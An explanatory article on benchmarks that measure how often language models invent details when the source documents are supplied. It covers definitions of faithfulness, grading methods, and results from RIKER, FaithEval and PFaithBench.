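# Benchmarks for fabrication by language models when the facts are supplied: how they score, how large they are and what they miss

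## What counts as fabrication when the facts are supplied

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state invented details as fact. Researchers usually call this hallucination, a word that covers several failures. In one, the model has the relevant documents in its prompt but answers with a detail that appears nowhere in them. A benchmark for this failure combines documents, questions and a scoring method so that researchers can compare how often different models do it.

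In commercial use, models are often given the facts they need. A company pastes a contract into the prompt, a search system fetches passages and adds them (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), or an assistant looks up notes it stored in earlier conversations. The *source* is the documents, passages or notes that the model receives and must rely on. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), a study from the enterprise AI company Kamiwaza AI, describes the task as answering from what is in the documents, "and only what is in them". In Google's FACTS Grounding test, each prompt contains a document, a request and an instruction to answer from the document alone (*The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025). This restriction lets anyone who has the source check the answer against it for errors.

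### Five answers about a lease

One example is a short lease adapted from RIKER, the benchmark that *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026) introduced. The lease runs from 1 March 2026 to 28 February 2027, sets the rent at $1,850 a month, due on the first, and has no clause about pets.

| Request | Model's answer | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the monthly rent? | $1,850 | Correct |
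| What is the monthly rent? | $1,580 | Misreading |
| What is the pet deposit? | $300 | Fabrication |
| What is the pet deposit? | The lease does not mention one. | Abstention, correct here |
| What rent does the tenant pay, and when? | $1,850 a month | Omission of the due date |

A *misreading* is a wrong answer to a question that the source does answer. *Fabrication* is stating specific information as if it were in the source when it is not. An *abstention* is an answer that says the information is unknown or absent from the source. An *absent-fact question*, like the one about the pet deposit, is one where abstention is the only correct answer. The omission in the last row contains no false claim, but the tenant still doesn't know when to pay. *Fact recall* is the share of the relevant facts in the source that the answer states correctly, which in that row is one out of two.

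Telling misreading from fabrication depends on the question as much as on the answer. The figure $1,580 isn't in the lease either, but the model may have swapped two digits or made the number up, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Asking for the pet deposit removes that doubt, because this lease has no pet deposit to misread. With fifty leases, some doubt returns, because the model might have copied the deposit from another lease. Roig therefore gets the clearest evidence of fabrication from questions about people and companies that appear in none of the documents, where any specific answer has to be invented.

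Abstention can also be wrong, as when a model answers "The lease does not state the rent" about a lease that does. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a benchmark that checks each step of a model's written reasoning against the source, includes this failure in an error category called evidence neglect. A model that abstains on every question never fabricates, so a fabrication rate of zero means little without a measure of fact recall.

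Inferences are harder to classify. "The lease lasts twelve months" doesn't appear in the text but follows from the two dates, and Pham and colleagues count a valid deduction from the source as faithful. "Pets are not allowed" and "No pet deposit is required" don't follow, though they look equally cautious, because a missing clause establishes neither a ban nor an exemption.

### Faithfulness and truth

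An answer is *faithful* when the source supports every claim in it, which is separate from whether those claims are true. Suppose the building's house rules, which the model has never received, set a pet deposit of $300, and the landlord and tenant later agreed by letter to raise the rent to $1,950. Answers can then be faithful and true, faithful but false, unfaithful but true, or unfaithful and false.

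| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| The lease supports it | "The lease lasts twelve months." | "The rent is $1,850." |
| The lease does not support it | "The pet deposit is $300." | "The pet deposit is $500." |

Researchers disagree about whether the $300, which is true but unsupported, counts as fabrication. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a Google Research study, called such a statement a factual hallucination and measured how common it was. Trained annotators read 500 BBC articles, each with four one-sentence summaries from the summarization systems of the time and one by the BBC's own journalists. All three annotators of an item marked some unsupported material in 76.9% of the journalists' summaries. The journalists had written these sentences to introduce the articles and had drawn on what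 they already knew, and the study presumed their additions were true without checking them. Over 90% of the material that the systems added from outside the article was false, but those systems are six years old and the figure doesn't measure current error rates. The journalists' summaries are more lasting evidence, since they show that competent writers often add unsupported material when nobody tells them not to.

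Maynez and colleagues concluded that additions are acceptable in a summary if they are true and improve it. Later work is mostly stricter, though the standard varies with the task. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found very low tolerance for additions in summarization and greater tolerance in open-ended conversation, where a reply should also be engaging.

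If a test tells the model to use only the source, the $300 counts as fabrication even if it is correct. This seems the right rule for a lease, because the person asking can't tell whether a guess is correct, and a correct guess about this building is no reason to expect one about the next.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that every test assumes a reference for what is true, a view of that reference that the model can see, and a policy for which source takes precedence when two conflict. In their example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher would mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who tests general knowledge would accept it. Both judgments are correct under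 their own rules, so a claim that some technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" means little without the rule used to count them.

The conflict also arises in practice, because a model's training influences how it handles every document. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Tencent and several universities, gives the example of a model whose training favours "Tokyo" while the supplied text is about Paris 2024. The model can then answer wrongly even though the right answer is in the prompt.

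Benchmarks define faithfulness differently. In RIKER, it is the share of correct answers across questions about absent facts and questions that a single document answers. A wrong rent lowers this score as much as an invented deposit does, so the score isn't a fabrication rate. Roig reports fabrication separately.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Much of the literature sorts errors with two older terms. Maynez and colleagues called an error *intrinsic* when a summary misuses material from the document, and *extrinsic* when it adds material that a reader could not infer from it. In the standard version by Ji and colleagues, intrinsic output contradicts the source, while the source can neither support nor contradict extrinsic output. Under both versions, the wrong rent is intrinsic and the invented $300 is extrinsic.

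The 2020 and 2022 wordings classify an answer such as "The pet deposit is $1,850" differently. The figure comes from the lease, so the error is arguably intrinsic on the 2020 wording. It is extrinsic on the 2022 wording because nothing in the lease contradicts the answer.

Huang (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, proposed a different division for language models, between factuality hallucination (errors about the world) and faithfulness hallucination (departures from the input). Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, objected that this division confuses hallucination with being wrong. In their example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 says the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo, which is out of date but not invented.

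The 2025 paper kept the two older terms but changed what each is measured against. An extrinsic hallucination is now "a generation which is not consistent with the *training data*", and an intrinsic one is "a generation which is not consistent with the *input context*". The intrinsic class now explicitly includes content that the input doesn't support as well as content that contradicts it. The invented pet deposit was therefore extrinsic under the 2022 definitions and is intrinsic under the 2025 ones, although Ji, Bang and Pascale Fung co-wrote both papers.

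The new definition is ambiguous, because Bang and colleagues also say that the input context can neither support nor refute an extrinsic hallucination. This is the 2022 criterion, and the $300 meets it. Their choice of tasks makes it fairly clear that they mean "extrinsic" to cover answers written without a source document, since none of their three new extrinsic tests supplies one. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) sorts benchmarks the same way and classes RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers with word-by-word annotations of errors, as intrinsic. Two papers may therefore use "extrinsic" for different kinds of error, and the first thing to check is the date of the definition each one uses.

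The extrinsic tests in HalluLens are closed-book, meaning the model must answer from training alone. Thoresen and Smart (2026) point out in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* that such tests measure knowledge a model acquired in training. They may miss errors about a supplied text. A model can fail a closed-book test because it never learned the fact, whereas in the lease example the rent is in the prompt and the model can check that there is no pet clause.

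### Source, request, answer and grader

Any benchmark of this kind consists of a source, a request, the model's answer, and a grader that decides whether the answer is acceptable. There are three kinds of grader.

- *Rule-based scoring* uses a fixed program, such as an exact match against an answer key, and gives the same output the same score every time.
- A *judge model* is a language model that receives a prompt to decide whether the source supports an answer.
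- An *entailment classifier* is a smaller model whose training teaches it to score whether one text follows from another.

A system can easily score well if the grader checks only for support. Maynez and colleagues, who built an early entailment classifier, noted that the first sentence of any document follows from the document, so a system could score perfectly by copying it. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) addresses this by having judge models first disqualify answers that do not fulfil the request, then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining ones.

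The *fabrication rate* also depends on what a benchmark counts. It is the share of test items on which the grader scores the model as fabricating, unless the benchmark counts claims or words instead. Thoresen and Smart, of the Alexandra Institute in Denmark, counted both answers and tokens (words or pieces of words) when they tested a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on questions about Icelandic text. Their trained classifier flagged 36% of the tokens in the model's answers, and 60% of those same answers contained at least one flagged token.

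A grader that sees only the final answer can also miss unfaithful reasoning, because the answer may still be correct. Pham and colleagues had people label 437 traces of step-by-step reasoning and found that 49.5% of those with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct result. They had picked traces on which judge models disagreed, so the share in ordinary use may well differ.

Graders make two kinds of mistakes. The *miss rate* is the share of real fabrications that a grader passes, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of faithful answers that it flags. If 100 of 1,000 answers contain a fabrication, a grader with a miss rate of 20% catches 80 of them. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it also flags 45 of the 900 faithful answers. The published fabrication rate would then be 12.5%, although the true rate is 10%. Thoresen and Smart warn that false alarms may have inflated their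 own rates, particularly in languages with noisier training data.

Even with a perfect grader, the measured fabrication rate would be uncertain because the test has a limited number of questions. A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range around the measured rate. The usual choice is a 95% interval, which means that if the test were repeated 100 times with fresh questions, about 95 of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. If a model fabricates on 5 of 100 questions, the interval runs from roughly 2% to 11%, depending slightly on the formula. A second model that fabricates on 8 of 100 may therefore be no worse.

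Many benchmarks also use several *runs*, or complete passes of a model through the test set. Roig made eight for each combination of model, document length and other settings. The questions are the same in every run, so repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary between attempts, but not how it would do on other questions.

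## Synthetic documents with a built-in answer key

A grader needs an answer key that records what each document states and, for absent-fact questions, proves what it leaves out. With real documents, people have to read everything and write the key by hand, which is slow, and the key stops being useful once the documents have leaked into the training data of new models. RIKER, which Roig published in January 2026, uses a program that invents the facts first and then produces documents containing them, so the key is complete before the first document exists. The documents imitate the paperwork of a large company, and Roig works at Kamiwaza AI, which sells enterprise AI.

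### From database to documents

The program first fills a small relational database with people, companies, addresses, dates and amounts, and the relationships among them, such as which tenants rent from which landlord. For every lease, the database also records whether each optional clause is present.

Templates then turn these records into three types of document: commercial leases, field reports in which sales agents describe their dealings with prospective tenants, and staff evaluations. The program varies the style (formal, semi-formal or casual), the order of the sections and the standard wording around the facts. In the first study, the smallest collection contained 110 documents (10 leases, 44 field reports and 56 evaluations), totalling about 32,000 tokens. The largest contained 637 documents, totalling about 200,000 tokens.

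RIKER fills shared pools of names at the start and uses them for every type of document, so that the documents don't contradict each other. The agents who close leases, the employees who write field reports and the sales staff in the evaluations all come from the same pool, and a field report about a particular lease always names that lease's agent. Roig calls the result a "Coherent Simulated Universe". If the program wrote every document independently, one evaluation might name an employee as head of sales and the next might put the same person in accounts under a different manager. A question such as which manager wrote the most evaluations this quarter would then have no sensible answer.

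All of this text comes from templates rather than a language model. Roig cites earlier research in which smaller models were biased towards data they had generated themselves, so a benchmark written by one model might favour it over others. Templates also keep the documents consistent with the answer key. A language model asked to write a lease might add a plausible pet clause that isn't in the database, and the key would then be wrong about that lease. However, the templated prose varies less than a real company's paperwork.

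With a new random seed, the same program produces a new collection with different names, dates and amounts but the same structure. This is RIKER's defence against contamination, in which test material enters a model's training data and the model recalls answers instead of finding them in the documents. If one collection leaks, researchers can generate another, and the strongest models scored almost the same on four collections that Roig generated. The defence depends on the variety in the generator, as Roig acknowledges, because a program with few templates and names keeps producing nearly the same documents. It also can't stop a developer from training a model on thousands of RIKER-style leases, which would give the model practice with the format even though it wouldn't know the answers to a new test.

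### Twelve levels of question

The questions come from the same database as the documents. For questions that need a count or a sum, the program computes the answer with a database query.

| Level | What the question asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **One document** | | |
| L01 | A fact stated outright | What is the monthly rent? |
| L02 | A fact that needs a small inference | How long does the lease last? |
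| L03 | A fact from an optional section | What is the pet deposit? |
| L04 | A fact that meets several conditions | Who is the agent for X's lease with Y that starts on a given date? |
| **Several documents** | | |
| L05 | A count | How many leases does landlord X have? |
| L06 | A sum or average | What is the total monthly rent across all leases? |
| L07 | A comparison | Which landlord has more leases, X or Y? |
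| L08 | A list | Who are all of landlord X's tenants? |
| L09 | A fact that takes more than one step | When does landlord X's most recent lease end? |
| L10 | A count for a period | How many leases were active in the third quarter of 2024? |
| **Absent facts** | | |
| L11 | A fact about someone who appears nowhere | What rent does Z pay? (No document mentions Z.) |
| L12 | An optional field that one document lacks | What is the early termination fee in X's lease? (It has none.) |

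For L11, the program takes names from the part of the pool that no document uses. These names are of the same sort as those in the documents, so a model can't tell from the name alone that the person is missing. The correct answer is "Unknown" or an equivalent at L11 and "N/A" or an equivalent at L12.

RIKER's fabrication rate is the combined error rate on L11 and L12, and both of Roig's papers report only this figure. It probably overstates pure invention by an unknown amount, because a wrong answer at L12 may be a misreading of another lease.

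Roig calls the share of correct answers to L01–L04 "grounding". Each of these questions asks for a single fact, so the score is close to fact recall as defined earlier. A few correct answers may be abstentions, though, because the pet deposit in an L03 question "may be N/A". Roig leaves L05–L10 out of the hallucination measures. A model can get a count wrong without fabricating anything, by missing a document or adding badly.

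RIKER's rule-based scoring has four rules, and each question specifies one of them:

- Exact match applies to names and to yes-or-no answers.
- Number extraction finds the figure in the answer and allows for differences in format.
- Set comparison checks a list against the key in any order.
- Listed equivalents accept any of several known forms of the right answer. Roig calls this rule "semantic equivalence", but no model judges the meaning.

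The questions also specify a reply format, such as a number alone or a line that begins "Final answer:". This makes replies easier for the program to score, although rule-based scoring can still reject a correct answer if it comes in an unexpected form.

### How often the models fabricated

The larger of the two studies, from March 2026, covered 35 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Roig placed the whole collection of documents in the prompt, at lengths of 32K, 128K and 200K tokens. Each model answered at four temperatures, with eight runs per setting, and the experiment processed 172 billion tokens. Only 26 models could take 128K tokens, and Roig tested 11 at 200K.

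The main results are best-case rates, because Roig picked the temperature and hardware that gave the lowest fabrication rate for each model and length. Selected results show how widely the models differ.

| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | – |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 3.37% | 12.43% | – |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
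| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.51% | 30.62% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | – |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 78.27% | 85.76% | – |

At 32K, GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate, 1.19%, and seven of the 35 models stayed below 10%. The median was about 25%, so a typical model gave an invented or misread answer to one absent-fact question in four. These rates are slightly optimistic, because the lowest of several measured rates partly reflects luck and a company wouldn't know in advance which setting to choose. At the setting that gave GLM 4.5 its highest overall accuracy, its fabrication rate was 1.88%.

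All 11 models tested at 200K exceeded 10%, and Qwen3 Next 80B had the lowest rate at 10.25%. Of the five models that had been below 10% at 128K, Roig tested only Qwen3 Next at 200K. The other four include GLM 4.5, whose rate at 128K was less than half of Qwen3 Next's. The result therefore doesn't show that every model of the time would have exceeded 10% at 200K.

Models usually fabricated more when prompts were longer. Between 32K and 128K, the best-case rate rose for 19 of the 26 models tested at both lengths and fell for seven. The largest increase was GLM 4.6's, from 13.75% at 128K to 69.53% at 200K. Roig calls context length the strongest driver of increased fabrication. In this design, though, longer prompts also contain more documents. In the first study, the number of leases rose from 10 at 32K to 60 at 200K. More leases mean more termination fees to copy by mistake, so the experiment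 can't separate the effect of length from that of having many similar records.

Roig also concludes that a model's family predicts its fabrication rate better than its size does. Meta's Llama 3.1 supports the point about size, since the 70-billion-parameter version fabricated more often than the 8-billion-parameter one. The case for family is weaker, because results also varied widely within families. The 405-billion-parameter Llama did much better than both smaller versions, and GLM 4.7 had a rate more than ten times that of the older GLM 4.5 at 32K.

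The hardware made little difference, with one exception. At 32K and temperature zero, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated on 14.38% of absent-fact questions on AMD chips and 6.35% on Nvidia chips. Roig suspects that the software serving the model caused the gap, because the AMD and Nvidia machines ran versions about two months apart. If that is right, a routine software update can double or halve a model's measured fabrication rate, and comparisons between models should use the same version.

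Nobody outside the project has confirmed these numbers, a limitation the March paper acknowledges. The computing time came from Signal65, a technology research and advisory firm that works with Kamiwaza on its benchmarks. The paper also has small inconsistencies. For example, Roig writes that 17 of the 35 models exceeded 25% at 32K, but the table of best-case rates shows 20. Roig discloses that generative AI drafted most of the text and produced all the tables from the raw data, and that people then reviewed them. Roig also promises to release the raw answers, which would let others score them again.

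### Temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable one. Many developers use zero for factual work because they assume that less randomness means fewer fabrications.

Roig compared four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0) in 90 combinations of model, prompt length and hardware. A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of them (60%), but a higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 (53%). Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models.

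The 53% doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because "higher" covers three of the four settings. If temperature had no effect, each setting would be best about a quarter of the time, so zero would be best in around 22 of the 90 comparisons, but it was best in 42. A fairer reading is that no temperature reliably reduces fabrication across models. Temperature also matters far less than the choice of model, since changing it seldom moved a model's overall accuracy by more than three points.

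The evidence is much clearer for a different failure, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the output limit. At 200K tokens, GLM 4.7 did this in 2.59% of its answers at temperature zero and in 0.05% at temperature 1.0. For Llama 3.1 8B at 128K, the rate fell from 14.05% to 2.05%. According to Roig, a model at temperature zero can't stop repeating itself once repetition has become the most probable continuation, while a little randomness can break the loop. In the first study, these loops occurred mostly on questions that span several documents and rarely on absent-fact questions, so they can't account for much of the fabrication rate.

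Raising the temperature can also lower accuracy. When Roig moved GLM 4.6 from 0.4 to 1.0 at 200K, runaway answers dropped from 184 to 4, but overall accuracy fell from 37% to 27%. The advice in the March paper is to use 0.4 or 0.7 where a system must reliably produce an answer, and to test the particular model first.

### Newer models and OpenAI's models

Some of the March paper's conclusions were out of date three months later. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (Lewis, 2026) reports results for 91 models at 32K, 72 at 128K and 54 at 200K. Lewis is an analyst at Signal65, which produced the report with Kamiwaza, so the report extends the earlier work but doesn't replicate it independently. Lewis discloses that Signal65 advises technology companies that the report mentions. The counts include variants of the same model, such as compressed versions and versions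 with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

Lewis gives the share of absent-fact questions that each model answered correctly, averaged over several runs. Subtracting that share from 100% gives the fabrication rate. At 200K, 18 of the 54 variants had rates below 10%, and three were below 1%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B with thinking and a compressed version of it both had rates of 0.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort had a rate of 0.7%. The 10% floor that Roig found at this length was a limit of the models in the March study, and newer models have gone well below it.

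The only proprietary models in the report are OpenAI's, and their fabrication rates vary widely. At 32K, GPT-5 fabricated on 1.3% of absent-fact questions at medium reasoning effort, while GPT-5-Chat did so on 21.4%. GPT-5.4-Mini fabricated on 18.5% at medium effort and 20.9% at high effort. The report has no results for Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, but it does include Google's open-weight Gemma models.

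Lewis also disagrees with Roig about prompt length, inferring that hallucination is less sensitive to it than fact-finding is. Averaged over the models, accuracy on absent-fact questions fell by 2.79% at 128K and by 9.78% at 200K, less than on either of the other groups of questions. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of models, since the newer ones that hold most of the top places in the June results hardly change between 32K and 200K. GLM 4.6 fell sharply in this report as well, from 91.7% correct to 30.5%. A buyer therefore can't assume either pattern and has to look up or measure how the particular model performs at the length it will handle.

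### Finding facts and declining to invent them

Roig argues that reading documents well and noticing when something isn't in them are separate abilities. The best example in the March study is a pair of models at 32K. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B did almost equally well on single-document questions, answering 91.47% and 90.18% correctly. On questions about absent facts, however, GLM 4.5 Air fabricated 3.37% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 49.50%. A test that asked only about facts in the documents would not have shown this difference.

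Finding facts and avoiding fabrication are only partly separate abilities. In the March results for all 35 models at 32K, the correlation between fact recall and fabrication rate is about −0.7, where −1 would mean that one score predicts the other perfectly. That is stronger than Roig's description of the two abilities as "weakly correlated", and it means that models that are better at finding facts generally fabricate less. Much of the correlation comes from the small models at the bottom, which are bad at both. Among models that find nine facts in ten, the group most companies would be choosing from, fabrication rates range from about 1% to nearly 50%.

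The June report contains stronger evidence because it shows the same model in two modes. The figures below are for 32K, and the fabrication rates are again calculated from Lewis's reported accuracy.

| Model | Thinking | Correct on single-document questions | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | Off | 92.5% | 69.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | On | 94.6% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 98.4% | 15.9% |
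| GPT-5.4 | Medium | 97.1% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Off | 99.1% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | On | 99.7% | 28.4% |

Of the 16 models that Lewis tested at 32K both with and without thinking, 12 fabricated less with thinking and four fabricated more. Thinking cut the fabrication rate of Nvidia's Nemotron from 70% to 2% and barely changed how well it found facts in a single document. It made GPT-5.4 slightly worse at finding facts but a tenth as likely to fabricate. Qwen3.6-27B in thinking mode had the highest single-document score of all 91 variants, but it fabricated on more than a quarter of the absent-fact questions, twice as often as without thinking.

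It is less certain why a model can be good at one of these abilities and bad at the other. To answer a question about a fact in the lease, a model has to find only one matching passage, but to answer that no such fact exists, it has to conclude that nothing in the whole collection matches and then write "Unknown" where it would normally write a name or a number. Roig suspects that the developers of the models with low rates trained them specifically to do this. That would fit the pattern, but the study includes no information about the models' training data, and the Nemotron result shows that one set of trained parameters can produce both a very high rate and a very low one.

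The separation also shows why the fabrication rate shouldn't be read alone. At 128K, Llama 3.2 1B had a best-case fabrication rate of 28.33% in the March study, slightly lower than the 30.62% of Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 400 times its size. But in the June report, the small model correctly answered only 13.5% of the single-document questions at that length, while the large one correctly answered 67.3%.

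### Does failure on synthetic documents predict failure on real ones?

According to Roig, a system that can't extract known facts from synthetic documents "will fail on real documents", but a good RIKER score doesn't guarantee good performance on them.

RIKER's documents are in English, cover three types of business record and contain none of the scanning errors, inconsistent formatting or contradictions between sources found in real company archives. A model could handle every template perfectly and still make mistakes on a photographed lease with a handwritten amendment.

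The second half goes further than the evidence. Neither of Roig's papers compares RIKER scores with scores on real documents, so the claim depends on the argument that synthetic documents are easier. A single model that did badly on RIKER and well on real contracts would disprove the claim, and there are reasons to think such a model could exist.

RIKER puts the entire collection in the prompt, while many companies use a search system that passes the model only a few relevant pages. GLM 4.6 fabricated on 69.53% of the absent-fact questions with 200K tokens in its prompt and on 7.04% with 32K. The failure at 200K might never occur in a system that sends it only a few leases at a time. Roig acknowledges in the limitations section that the study didn't test retrieval, but a necessary condition would have to hold in retrieval systems too.

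Synthetic documents may also be harder than real ones in some respects. Leases from the same few templates are very similar, so a model may confuse them more easily than it would confuse contracts written by different lawyers in different years. The format instructions could also encourage fabrication, because a model that has to reply with only a number is under some pressure to produce one, whereas a colleague asking about a pet deposit would accept a sentence saying there isn't one. Roig doesn't measure how much either factor contributes to the fabrication rate.

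For the simplest questions, the claim is still convincing. In the March study, Llama 3.2 1B found about 15% of the facts in single documents at 32K, and it is unlikely to do better on longer, messier leases. For fabrication, the claim is a reasonable hypothesis, but it lacks a threshold for failure. RIKER produces only a rate, and neither paper estimates what rate to expect on a company's own leases from a model that scores 5% or 25% on synthetic ones. A company could test the claim by writing questions about its own contracts, including some about clauses the contracts lack, and checking whether the models with the worst RIKER scores also do worst there.

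## Passages altered to remove, contradict or change a fact

The tenants and landlords in RIKER are fictional, so a model can't have learned about them in training. Real documents often cover subjects that also appeared in a model's training data, so a correct answer could have come from the passage or from memory. To find out which, researchers change one thing in the passage and ask the same question again.

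Suppose a passage says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If an editor changes every mention of Canberra to Perth and the model still answers Canberra, the answer almost certainly came from training. If the editor deletes the fact instead, a model that relies on the passage should abstain. The original passage is the control, because a model that fails on both the original and an altered version may just be bad at reading that kind of text.

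### How FaithEval altered its passages

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) has 4,900 problems built on this principle, divided into three tasks. Most of the team worked at Salesforce AI Research, part of the business-software company, and they tested no Salesforce models.

| Task | Passage | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | In 2015, 12.8% of Dallas commuters carpooled and 3.5% took transit. | Which group was larger in 2009? | Unknown |
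| Inconsistent | The tiger in *Life of Pi* is Richard Parker in one document and William Shakespeare in another. | What is the tiger's name? | Conflict |
| Counterfactual | Several paragraphs describe the supposed magnetism of wood. | Why does a tree branch float on water? (four options) | Wood is magnetic |

For the first two tasks, the team took questions and passages from ten existing datasets, including encyclopedia articles, news, biomedicine and school textbooks, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to edit the passages. To make about 2,400 unanswerable items, they had it go through each passage sentence by sentence and remove or replace whatever supported the answer. For 1,500 inconsistent items, they used it to write a second version of the passage with evidence for an invented answer, and put both versions in the test prompt.

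The 1,000 counterfactual items began as schoolchildren's multiple-choice science questions, which had no passages. For each one, the team picked a wrong option at random, and GPT-4o wrote several paragraphs that included fabricated evidence for it.

A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then checked that each new passage supported the intended answer and no other. Three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk also judged the unanswerable and inconsistent items, and the team kept those a majority approved. The workers agreed on more than 98% of the unanswerable items.

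The counterfactual items had a weaker check, in which a program looked for the words of the answer in the passage. Only 68.9% of the passages contain the exact answer phrase. The published passage about wood describes old experiments with magnets at length but barely connects magnetism with floating, so a careful reader could decide that it doesn't answer the question. However, people gave the intended answer 95% of the time on a separate sample, and the models showed the same pattern when the team kept only the passages with the exact phrase.

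Every prompt tells the model to use only the passage. Prompts for the unanswerable task also tell it to answer "unknown" if the information is missing, and those for the inconsistent task tell it to answer "conflict" if the documents disagree. Scoring is rule-based, and a reply counts as correct if it contains the expected answer.

A looser version of the rule also accepts other signs of abstention, including the word "not", so "Carpooling, not transit" would pass as an abstention on the Dallas question. GPT-4o scored 59.7% under the strict rule and 59.9% under the loose one, but Microsoft's Phi-3-medium rose from 7.4% to 25.3%. The scores don't show how much of that gain was real abstention, so the strict figures are safer to use.

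Only the unanswerable task yields a fabrication rate, because the wrong answers in the other two tasks are not invented. When the source contradicts itself, a model that answers "Richard Parker" is repeating one of the source's claims without mentioning the disagreement. "Wood is buoyant" is a true statement, and it is marked wrong only because the passage was changed to say something else.

### What the 2024 models did

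Ming and colleagues tested 18 models that were available by September 2024, so the scores below do not show how current products perform. The scores use the strict rule.

| Model | Unanswerable | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.8% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.4% | 14.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 7.4% | 4.0% |

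Even the best model failed to say "unknown" on almost 38% of the unanswerable questions, although the prompt had told it when to do so. High accuracy on the original passages did little to prevent this failure. Phi-3-medium answered 75.8% of the questions correctly from those passages, close to the best score of 80.1%, but almost never said "unknown" once the answer was removed.

The average also hides large differences between the ten datasets. GPT-4o abstained correctly on 81.2% of the items from HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, but on only 18.0% of those from SearchQA, which uses search results. No model scored above 24.4% on SearchQA. The scores don't show whether the models answered those questions from memory or some edited passages still revealed the answer.

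On the counterfactual task, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without a passage, but gave the answer in the false passage only 47.5% of the time. It ranked first of 18 models without passages and 17th with them, while Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, rose from last to third. Greater knowledge of school science may make a model less likely to give a false passage's answer. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked third without passages and second with them, so a model can answer correctly on its own and still report what a passage contains.

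Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised scores on the unanswerable and inconsistent tasks, but the best score on the unanswerable task was still only 71.8%. The models were instructed to give a short answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning can't have guided the answer. Some of the gain may come from the scoring rule, since a longer reply is more likely to include the word "unknown".

### Newer models on the same alterations

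*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded a model during training for answers the supplied text supported. Although the training used unrelated datasets, the model did better on FaithEval's counterfactual items than one rewarded only for correct answers. Whether a model follows the passage therefore depends at least partly on how developers train it.

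The closest comparison for recent models is PFaithBench, introduced in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026). The team, from Hong Kong Baptist University and Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, tested 39 variants of open-weight models, counting thinking and non-thinking modes separately. Like FaithEval, PFaithBench removes and changes facts, but it has different items and uses a judge model, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

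Each of its 3,344 questions appears twice, once with a passage that answers it and once with the key fact missing. This pairing shows whether a model changes its behaviour when the evidence is removed, which separate averages can't show. The figures below are averages over the benchmark's four sets of questions.

| Model | Answered when the fact was missing | Abstained when it was present | Right on both versions |
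|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 17.3% | 8.6% | 64.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, not thinking | 27.9% | 6.4% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 7.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking | 56.6% | 2.1% | 33.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 32.4% |

The first column of figures is the fabrication rate on absent-fact questions. On these averages, 34 of the 39 variants answered when the evidence was missing more often than they abstained when it was present. Olmo 3 7B had the lowest fabrication rate, but it refused almost half of the questions it could have answered.

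Thinking doubled the fabrication rate of Qwen3.6-27B, as it had in the June RIKER results. The two tests used different documents and different graders, so a quirk of either test is an unlikely explanation. Thinking raised the rate in 10 of the 12 Qwen models that the team tested with and without thinking. But it lowered the rate in Qwen3.5-9B from 32.1% to 17.3%, so the effect doesn't hold for the whole family.

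Every model sometimes gave the correct answer when the passage no longer contained it, and in most families the larger models did so more often. This is the clearest sign that the answers came from training. A user who fact-checked a model's unsupported answers would find some of them correct and might trust the system more than it deserves.

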